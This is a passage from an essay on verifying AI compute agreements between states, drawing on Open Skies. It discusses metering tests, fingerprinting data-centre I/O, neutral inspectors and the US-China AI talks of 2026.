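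A technical body could change limits more quickly by majority vote, but a secretive state would then lose its veto over finer measurements. The parties could instead agree on tests and leave the exact settings to engineers. One test might require that analysts do no better than guessing at telling two models apart, and another that inspectors recognise at least nine out of ten known training runs. When new chips or methods made the meter fail a test, engineers could adjust its averaging time without new negotiations.

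Sometimes no averaging time would pass both tests. The parties would then know that this kind of reading can no longer both protect the models and reveal violations, and diplomats would have to agree on another kind. That would be better than discovering years later that a fixed limit has stopped working. But each side could still manipulate the tests, for example by choosing models that are unusually easy or hard to tell apart.

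### Who should see the readings

Sharing Open Skies images with every party suited the Soviet Union and small countries without satellites. Sharing readings from AI facilities that widely would suit AI companies much less, because their competitors may be based in several of the countries that receive the data.

Most technical proposals therefore keep the detailed data from the other side. Baker and colleagues would do this with network taps, and Scher and Thiergart with a trusted data centre. Both ideas depend on computers that each side trusts the other not to have tampered with, and engineers have not yet built these.

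*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* tries to avoid this difficulty by proposing to record evidence where the data centre connects to the outside world, not on each chip. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of data. It does not contain the data, but even a small change to the data produces a different code. If inspectors held the fingerprints and the operator kept the data, the operator could not later present altered records unnoticed.

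Fingerprints establish what evidence exists, but someone still has to examine samples of the original data to find out whether the operator obeyed the rules. That person could see users' messages or parts of a model. Fingerprints only make it possible to postpone this examination and limit it to a few samples.

A neutral party could examine the samples. At a seminar in Sarajevo in February 1997, diplomats and officers discussed an Open Skies arrangement for Bosnia and Herzegovina, which would have needed aircraft from other countries. According to Dunay and colleagues, the participants saw this as an advantage because a neutral state would also report any threatening activity and other countries would be more likely to respond. An international agency could fill this role for AI and tell the parties only whether a site had complied. Its staff would hold several countries' secrets, which would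 make them an obvious target for spies.

Whichever arrangement the parties choose, the monitored state should receive a copy of everything that leaves its data centre, just as the observed party receives copies of the images under Open Skies.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks of AI, but the commitments they have announced do not depend on measurements inside data centres. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and the two are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), a short report by the Chinese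 state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither verification nor any limit on AI development.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the talks, President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

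Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Power meters and network taps could not verify this, because a weapon system uses much the same computing whether or not an officer approves its decision. The meters and taps also could not show whether a government had reported every serious incident.

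On 20 November RIA Novosti quoted Trump as saying that he and Xi had also agreed to develop joint safety measures for AI. Limited measurements would become relevant if those measures included a cap on computing or a ban on certain training runs. The two governments would start with less inspection experience than the Open Skies negotiators had. By 1990 the Soviet Union had accepted foreign inspectors under two earlier agreements, while the United States and China have never inspected each other's AI data centres.
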